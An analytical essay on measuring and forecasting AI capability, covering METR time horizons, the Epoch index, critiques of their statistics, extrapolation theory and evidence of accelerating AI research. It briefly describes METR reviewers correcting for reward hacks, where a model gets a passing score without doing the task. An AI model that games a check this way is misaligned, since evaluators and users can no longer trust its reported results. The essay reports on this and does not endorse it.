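The equation determines only how far apart models are, so Epoch has to choose a zero and a unit. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100.

The index has weaknesses that better fitting can't remove. If companies train their models for the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks, all the tests will overstate progress, and so will the index. It also assumes that one number can describe a model reasonably well, which Pinker would dispute. A model that was very good at mathematics but very bad at reading diagrams would fit the equation badly. A good fit shows that scores on these tests have tended to rise together among the models built so far, but not that they must, or that untested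 abilities rise with them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses AI capability in terms of the time a person needs for the same work. This is a familiar measure, whereas an index score of 150 means nothing to someone who has not seen the scale.

The procedure starts with a collection of tasks. The version METR used for most of 2026 had 228, grouped into 79 families of related tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some involve writing a single function or training a classifier, and the longest take a professional more than a day. Each comes with written instructions and usually a program that checks the answer.

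METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR could not obtain valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

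According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff then connect the AI model to a "scaffold", a program that gives it tools and passes it the results of its actions. They start six independent runs on each task and limit the time and the amount of text the model may produce. Software and human reviewers then look for reward hacks, in which the model gets a passing score without doing the job, and correct the scores. The evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

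The results are a long list of successes and failures, each attached to a human time. METR fits a logistic curve to the list:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of *t* lowers the term inside σ by β, so β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed pattern of successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that twenty variations on one puzzle do not count as much as twenty unrelated tasks.

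A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and, for illustration, a β of 0.6 has a σ(−0.6), or about 35%, chance of success on a twenty-hour task and about a 65% chance on a five-hour task. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which the term inside σ is 1.39, since σ(1.39) is 0.8. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, and ten hours halved 2.3 times is about two hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. With this slope, a model described as able to do ten-hour tasks would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about two hours or less.

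At a 99% success rate, the same formula gives a horizon of three minutes, 1/200 of the headline figure, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and that well under 1% of the tasks could be faulty. Otherwise, a few broken tasks could make every model's 99% horizon look like zero.

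The choice of curve also matters most at high reliability. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and calls the logistic curve a convenient form that does not explain how reasoning breaks down. It also tries a curve on which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if the model ran a constant risk of a fatal mistake per minute of human work. Both curves rank the models in much the same order and give horizons of similar size, but on the exponential curve the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, compared with a fifth in the example above.

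The 50% success rate could mean that a model always solves half of the tasks of that length and never solves the other half, or that it has an even chance of solving each one. METR says the truth is in between. GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. Every run had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) therefore argues that repeated runs of the same task can show how an agent fails as it works, which time-horizon curves cannot.

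### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, testing models released since 2019 on 170 tasks. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date), but the exponential fitted much better than either.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated that task horizons were doubling around every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically. The horizons of individual models rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025.

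In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the original 33 models, and the new figures mostly fell within the error bars of the old ones. This agreement is reassuring about the software and the new tasks, but it is not an independent check, because the two releases share 155 tasks. People had also been timed completing only five of the 31 long tasks, where human timings were most needed.

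Models soon became too capable for the new collection of tasks to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on the few it fails, so adding or removing a handful of tasks moves that point a long way. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

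On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update with longer tasks. The title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update also found that models fall short of people on work that needs judgement.

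That leaves two doubling times to extrapolate from. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times a 40-hour working week, so going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon takes 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a model would reach a one-year horizon after about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. If each takes seven months, it would get there after about 40 months, in early 2030.

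*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, makes a similar projection. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and extends the line to estimate when the horizon would reach a working day, week, month and year. It repeats this 10,000 times with different random selections of models to get a range of dates. The range reflects uncertainty from the selection of models but not from METR's tasks. The study calls the dates an extrapolation "if the fitted trend continues", not a forecast that AI will replace software products.

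A projection to a 2,000-hour horizon is also hard to interpret, because nobody has yet said what would count as reaching it. METR counts only coherent pieces of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task. People who spend 2,000 hours, about a working year, on one project normally have colleagues, a manager and a brief that changes. METR's original tasks had none of these. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback an employee would get, because none of the tasks involved working back and forth with a person.

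### How much the errors matter

Most criticism of time horizons concerns the estimates of how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) tests how much the results depend on these estimates. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it may be based on a few attempts or a guess. Accounting for that uncertainty widens the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28–47%, because a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. If METR's timings are all too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

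The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because halving METR's time estimate for every task would halve every model's horizon, which lowers the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

For the one-year projection, a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings. If today's horizon were 17 hours instead of 40, a model would reach 2,000 hours about four months later at the new rate, or about eight months later at the old one. The choice between the two rates changes the date by about 20 months. The growth rate therefore matters more than today's horizon for predicting when long horizons will arrive, and Kwa makes much the same point. He writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but he stands by the long-run trend.

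An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it was. The public data cannot rule this out. Kwa relays a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham about an error that could bias the trend in either direction. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so if the estimators consistently misjudge long tasks, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be partly wrong.

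Errors in estimated task length affect the recent doubling time much more than the long-run one. If METR has overestimated the length of its long tasks by a factor of two, it has added one false doubling. Six years at seven months per doubling contain about ten doublings, and removing one raises the doubling time to just under eight months. A single year at 3.6 months per doubling contains only 3.3 doublings, and removing one raises the doubling time to a little over five months, which is still faster than the historical rate. Today's horizon would also be 20 hours instead of 40, so a model would need 6.6 doublings to reach the one-year horizon of 2,000 hours and would get there about 14 months later. The 3.6-month figure is newer, but it deserves less confidence than the seven-month figure because it rests on tasks whose length is partly estimated.

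Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Using the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and fitted a curve relating difficulty to human time without requiring it to be straight. The curve was close to a straight line except between about two and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, so a 25-minute task is on average scarcely harder for an AI than a three-minute one.

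Nguyen and Fithian tested their version by repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. It did better than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual models the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The correction matters mainly for models of GPT-4's generation, which have horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and it moved some of those horizons outside METR's published error bars. For the strongest models the old and new curves are nearly the same, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

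This result does raise a problem for extrapolation. If the relation between human time and difficulty flattens once, it may flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than about 30 hours, the most that the collection covered. A flat stretch between one week and one month, for example, would let horizons grow quickly with little improvement in the models, while a steep one would slow that growth even if the models kept improving.

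The 80% horizons are less reliable. Jonas Moss calculates in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR overstates them by a factor of about ten. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower reliability more than the easy ones raise it. Moss adds that this shifts timelines by no more than about a year, which is consistent with the new rate, at which a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 12 months. Kwa, who calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought", notes that because the curve is fitted with only two numbers, a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve and therefore a *lower* 80% horizon.

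In March 2026, METR also corrected an error in its regularization, a mathematical penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR said the results were becoming more sensitive to such modeling choices because fewer tasks were still hard enough for the newest models. A 20% drop is about a month's growth at the new rate and is small compared with the error bars, but errors that mostly affect recent models can change the estimated growth rate.

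Two critics go further and doubt the trend itself. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the pseudonymous shash42, notes that the leading models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, even unintentionally. The post also argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic formula, because each additional task a model solves multiplies its horizon.

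That objection is half right, because the formula does convert steady gains in tasks solved into multiplied gains in hours. But the formula doesn't determine how soon the next gain comes. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the fit doesn't use release dates, and METR adds them only when it draws the chart. If new models had stopped solving longer tasks in 2024, the same formula would have produced a flat line. The small number of tasks is a better objection, at least to any single point. A reply under the post accepts that current measurements are noisy and easy to game, but says the trend is also supported by six years of earlier models and similar exponentials in other datasets.

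Nathan Witkin, who wrote "Against the METR Graph" (January 2026), denies that those other datasets corroborate METR's findings. In a comment at Transformer, an AI news site, he argues that they share METR's faults: many of their task lengths are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them.

METR's follow-up work on other domains found similar exponential trends but very different levels. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa also accepts part of Witkin's argument. Companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate the models' ability. If it has always done so by the same factor, the level is too high but the *trend* is still accurate.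 But if companies have trained harder for tests each year, some of the measured growth comes from test preparation, and none of the reanalyses of METR's own data could detect that. Comparing scores with work outside the tests could reveal it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between the two is large and widening.

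The measured rise is real in the sense that newer models regularly succeed at tasks that older models failed and that took people longer to complete. No statistical test so far has rejected the seven-month doubling time. The 3.6-month doubling time is plausible but less certain.

### The choice of axis

The same data can show AI progress as an exponential curve in time horizon or as a straight line in ability, so the steepening curve is not a direct picture of AI capability. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis assigns each model an ability score, similar in kind to the score behind the Epoch index. When they rescaled these scores and compared them with the logarithm of METR's horizons, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Ability on this scale has risen by roughly equal steps in equal times, and each step multiplies the horizon, just as each one-point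 increase in earthquake magnitude means the ground moves ten times as far.

Neither picture is the true one. Hours have the advantage of meaning something outside the test, but a tenfold increase in hours doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Because of the flat stretch, the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

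An index has a different limitation. Its zero is arbitrary, so one can meaningfully subtract scores but not divide them. GPT-5's 150 points are 15% more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but if Epoch had set the scale 100 points lower, the scores would be 50 and 30, a difference of 67%. Comparisons of speed avoid this problem because they don't depend on where the zero is or how large a point is. METR found that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast, and Cotra notes that the measure METR published was the company's internal version of the Epoch index. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend on the published chart as a straight line of 29 points a year. The same line would be an exponential curve if converted into hours, but neither version defines "twice as capable".

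The claim that AI will be 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030 means different things depending on whether capability is measured by compute, benchmark scores or task length.

| Axis | What 5,000 times GPT-4 would be | When the trend gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 10²⁹ operations | Mid-2028 to spring 2029, at Epoch AI's four- to fivefold growth a year |
| Effective compute | The same figure, counting better algorithms | About mid-2026, if algorithms add a further factor of three a year |
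| 50% time horizon | 333 hours, or two working months | Autumn 2027 at the new rate, late summer 2028 at the old one |
| GPQA score | Impossible, since 100% is only 2.6 times GPT-4's score | Never |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Undefined | No date |

The compute rows start from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and use Epoch's estimate that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The factor of three for algorithms is an illustrative assumption. The horizon row is based on horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 and 40 hours in November 2026, a 600-fold increase. The claim is conservative by this measure, because horizons would be more than 20,000 times GPT-4's by the start of 2030 even at the old rate, and about 750,000 times at the new rate.

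A 5,000-fold longer horizon raises a model's chance of success by a smaller factor, which depends on the length of the task. With β at 0.6, METR's formula gives GPT-4 a 77% chance on a one-minute task and its successor with the 333-hour horizon nearly 100%, a ratio of 1.3. On a one-hour task the chances are 9% and 99%, a ratio of 11, and on a 40-hour task they are 0.4% and 86%, a ratio of 220. The same progress can therefore look small or alarming, depending on whether someone quotes the first ratio, the last, or the 5,000-fold increase in horizon.

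GPT-4 is an especially poor baseline for horizons. Its four-minute horizon falls in the range where METR's estimates are least reliable and longer tasks are only slightly harder. Going from four minutes to 30 multiplies the horizon by 7.5 but takes only a slight improvement at the tasks. The 5,000 figure includes that factor of 7.5.

A forecaster could replace the slogan with a testable claim, such as that by the end of 2028 some AI model will succeed half the time at well-specified software tasks that take a professional two months. People could then debate which tasks to include, time professionals on them, and check whether any model succeeds half the time.

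## Whether the trends will continue

The second premise of the reply from trends is that measures of AI capability will keep rising. Some forecasters expect growth to flatten soon, and others expect it to speed up. Both groups work mostly from the same few dozen measurements.

### What licenses a projection

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any set of observations fits more than one pattern. In his example, an emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. If that date is still in the future, every emerald found to be green so far is also grue. The two words differ only in how they apply to emeralds that no one has examined by that date. In the same way, "horizons double every seven months" and "horizons double every seven months until the end of 2027 and then stop" fit the existing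 measurements equally well.

Goodman answered that we can trust a description when people have often used it to make successful predictions, as they have with "green". Whether AI trends will continue is therefore partly a question of how often exponential trends in technology have continued after someone noticed them.

Knowing what drives a trend is a second source of support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, identifies three inputs to forecasts that have real predictive value: compute trends, which follow from the economics of hardware; investment, which reflects the bets of people with money at stake; and scaling laws, which have held up in practice. Goodman's problem still applies, because the inputs have to continue too. But a forecaster who knows the inputs knows where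 to look for the end of the trend. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year while a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. Spending must then rise about 3.2-fold a year, which turns a $1 billion programme into a $1 trillion one in six years. Hardly anyone could pay for the next step, so this trend probably has a limit in the early 2030s that does not show on any chart of past compute.

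Revenue is easy to measure, but the total for AI companies can grow faster even if no single company speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, and found that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. This looks like a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of growth. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the growth rate of the total moves towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share rises. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue.

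### The record of 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested extrapolation on the cost records of 53 technologies. They projected each cost forward from past dates, using only earlier data, and compared the projections with what happened.

Their opening example shows how much cost trends can differ between technologies. After inflation, coal cost about the same in the 2010s as in 1890. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has roughly doubled or tripled since the first commercial plants. Solar modules fell from $256 a watt in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. A sceptic might ask how anyone in 2013 could rule out coal costs starting to fall quickly while solar costs levelled off.

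Farmer and Lafond's model is a random walk with drift. Let *y* be the logarithm of the cost. Each year,

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ,

where *μ* is the drift, the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. To forecast *τ* years ahead, they take the latest value and add *τ* times the drift estimated from past data.

The more usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats every departure from it as temporary, so an unusually good year should be followed by a return to the line. In a random walk, the gain is permanent. If AI time horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's four minutes, they would have reached about five hours in November 2026, but METR's estimate was about 40 hours. A forecaster who trusted the old line would expect progress to stall until the line reached 40 hours, while one using a random walk would forecast from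 40 hours. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

The model also shows how quickly forecasts get worse. Future shocks add up, which contributes *K*²*τ* to the variance of the error. The drift is uncertain as well, because the forecaster estimates it from only *m* past years, and that mistake repeats in every year of the forecast, which contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Together,

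variance of the error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

Suppose the yearly growth of time horizons has a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings and the forecaster has six years of data. The typical error is 0.9 doublings one year ahead, 1.3 after two years, 2.1 after four and 4.1 after ten. At the seven-month rate, horizons should grow 116-fold in four years, but the range within one standard deviation is 28-fold to about 480-fold. After ten years, the same margin is a factor of 17 in each direction. A forecaster who estimates the drift from only the latest year has a typical error of 2.0 doublings two years ahead, compared with 1.3 using all six years. This is another reason to trust a projection from the 3.6-month doubling time less than one from the seven-month doubling time.

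Real errors were larger than this formula predicts, because good years tended to follow good years. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the errors for different technologies and forecast horizons fitted a single distribution. Their data included several structural breaks, where a trend changed, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price of solar modules in 2030 would be at or above the 2013 price.

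This is good evidence that extrapolating exponentials for a few years beats assuming that they'll stop, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which don't measure what a technology can do, and their sample probably favors technologies that people found worth making for a long time, because those have long cost records. Most of the trends were also much slower than AI's. Solar modules have fallen in price by about 10% a year since 1980, halving every six or seven years. AI horizons have doubled about as many times since 2019 as solar prices would halve in a century, so if there is a limit, AI will reach it sooner.

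Knowing the inputs did little to improve forecasts of technology costs. Wright's law forecasts cost from cumulative production, while the generalised Moore's law uses only the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two kinds of forecast and found that in the vast majority of cases they erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, probably because production was growing steadily and so carried much the same information as the date. Knowing an input is more useful when its growth changes, for instance if investors stopped paying for larger training runs.

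### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Everyone in the debate accepts that growth in capability will slow at some point. The usual picture of such growth is the logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling *C*:

*L*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + e^(−*kt*)).

Long before the midpoint this is nearly the same as the exponential *E*(*t*) = *C*e^(*kt*). Dividing one by the other gives

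*L*/*E* = 1 − *L*/*C*.

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it follows early on by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling already reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. At 50%, it is half as high, or one doubling below, and at 90% it is a tenth as high, or 3.3 doublings below.

Suppose horizons have a ceiling of 80 hours. When they reach eight hours, the exponential gives 8.9, a difference no existing test could detect. By the time they reach 40 hours, the exponential gives 80, but even that gap would fall well within the error for a single model, since METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered more than a twelvefold range. Horizons could then double only once more before growth ended. Going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes about 3.2 of the original doubling times, which is 22 months if horizons start out doubling every seven months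 and 11 months if they start out doubling every 3.6.

An acceleration is almost as hard to detect in early data. On METR's original tasks, horizons had doubled every 196 days over the whole period (confidence interval 162 to 223) and every 165 days since 2023 (129 to 211). These intervals overlap too much to be sure that the pace had changed. When METR switched to a new task collection in January 2026, the doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell to 131 days.

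So the shape of the curve can't show whether growth will slow. An exponential curve shows no sign of a slowdown, and a logistic curve shows almost none a year before its midpoint. This doesn't support sceptics either, because the same data fit a ceiling of 80 hours and one of 80,000.

### A plateau predicted for 2026

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in AI capabilities had already begun to slow. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had tried a similar curve and placed the inflection point far in the future.

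The two groups disagree largely because they fitted their curves to different quantities. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a model with twice the expected horizon counts as the same error whether that horizon is two seconds or two hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so an error of a few seconds on GPT-2 is negligible and the last few models determine the curve's shape. Their logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but their method minimises this error and METR's does not. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

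Their second model gives a reason for the bend. It splits capability into the ability of a base model and the extra ability that comes from training it to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. The two multiply:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning).

In Ge and colleagues' model, base ability and reasoning each follow a logistic curve, with inflection points at 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026 respectively. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning took off as base models were levelling off. They prove more generally that a product of several staggered logistic curves grows exponentially before the first inflection point, grows at a falling rate between the first and the last, and then flattens. Their projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, then levels off unless there is another breakthrough on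 the scale of reasoning.

Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, thought that the models OpenAI and Anthropic released the same day had effectively debunked the paper "in real time". He was right about the simple logistic curve, which reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the fitted inflection date, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling was probably no higher than about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already matched that. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February 2026, had horizons of about 12 hours and six and a half hours, respectively.

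But no release in February could have refuted the two-part model, because it differed from METR's projection only from July. Later data can test the limit its formula sets on growth. After 6 June 2026, the reasoning part can at most double the horizon, and so can the base part, which is already past its own midpoint. Total growth from that date must therefore be less than fourfold. METR's seven-month line, continued from GPT-5, reaches about seven hours in early July 2026, which puts the highest possible plateau at just under 30 hours.

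Kinniment and colleagues found a figure of 40 hours in November, slightly above that limit. If METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two, the true figure is 20 hours, which is consistent with the model for now. Continued doubling through 2027 would still refute the model.

Ge and colleagues say they wanted only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Their exception for breakthroughs is harder to test, because one can always attribute further growth to a breakthrough after the fact. If long runs of growth consist of successive S-curves, how often new ones begin matters more to a forecaster than whether the overall curve is exponential, and two in seven years are too few to estimate a rate.

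Other forecasters predicted that limits on compute would slow progress. Much of the rapid progress in 2024 and 2025 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. At first this took a small share of training compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without increasing the total, but once the share is 50%, it can only double it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. One such forecast was that a slowdown would begin in 2026 and that horizons would be back on the seven-month trend in 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown, so the first half of that forecast looks wrong. The reasoning about compute is still sound, and there is still a year for the second half to come true.

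### Evidence that the pace has doubled

On 5 November 2026 METR published the best evidence so far that the trend has accelerated. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

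Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been climbing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's 95% confidence interval for that multiple was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a forecaster who had projected capability from compute alone would have missed the acceleration.

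When METR included models from all developers, the multiple fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The time horizons also suggest a smaller change for the field as a whole. They had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. Ability scores closely track the logarithm of the horizon, so a doubled pace should cut the doubling time to about 65 days, and a multiple of 1.4 should cut it to about 94. METR's November update reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. The comparison is loose because that update covered public models and different tasks, but it gives little support to the idea that the pace doubled across the industry.

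A sudden jump can also be mistaken for a steeper slope. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a class of model above its earlier Opus line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well.

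Projecting a line through a single jump assumes another jump of the same size every year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, gives two reasons why the model's lead might not last. Anthropic may have used more compute than its trend would suggest, in which case progress would slow again as compute returned to trend, or it may have tuned the model to its internal benchmarks.

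Readers can't check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of withholding information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that even people who had seen the material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

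The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely. A doubling is less certain, and readers have to trust METR's judgement to accept that AI caused most of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, so the acceleration was not itself a sign of imminent harm.

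### Whether faster progress feeds on itself

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that if only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. The range allows for uncertainty, and the figure of three assumes that training compute and better algorithms had contributed equally to the growth of effective compute.

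Algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments. She assumes a simple economic model, Cobb-Douglas, that weights the two equally, so output is the square root of their product. With experimental compute unchanged, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she puts the present boost to labour at about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold.

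Conversely, someone who finds a tenfold boost implausible has reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling, and the staff's own impressions are weak evidence that it did.

Cotra's headline projection is that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". A simplified example shows how this could happen and what it depends on. Let an "old year" be the amount of progress that used to take a year. If each old year of progress doubles the pace, then at today's doubled pace the next one takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the whole infinite series is over within twelve months. If each old year instead adds a fixed amount to the pace, so that it goes from two to three to four times the original, the next one still takes six months, but the following ones take four months and then three, and ten take about two years.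 Both cases begin with the same doubling, so METR's measurement of that doubling doesn't show which one applies.

Tom Davidson studies how AI might speed up its own development. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards shorter timelines, in which AI takes over AI research sooner than he had thought. He updates only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point until it produces superintelligence.

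An explosion needs a feedback loop with three links: better models must supply more research labour, more labour must increase the amount of effective research even if compute for experiments does not grow, and more research must produce better models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the third slightly stronger. On the second, the observed speed-up rules out the view that scarce compute would block any gain from extra labour. Compute could still become the bottleneck later, which he had always considered more plausible, or some algorithms may be discoverable only in larger training runs. He regards an explosion as far from inevitable. Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, which he thinks people could not handle.

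Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives general reasons to expect the loop to weaken. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He cites an estimate that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The part of a process that improves least also tends to limit the overall gain. If AI could do 90% of a research project ten times as fast and the other 10% no faster, the project would go only 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast. Hardware and energy also have physical limits. Finally, intelligence may grow much more slowly than the inputs that produce it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly steady gains in strength.

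METR's result doesn't refute these objections, because Thorstad is arguing against acceleration sustained over orders of magnitude, and one year at double the pace is far short of that. Cotra's estimate already includes the first objection, which is why she thinks the boost to labour must keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Some current evidence supports the second objection. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers judged none of them useful. If choosing what to investigate remains slow human work, it could be the 10% that limits the rest. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the material that Anthropic redacted.

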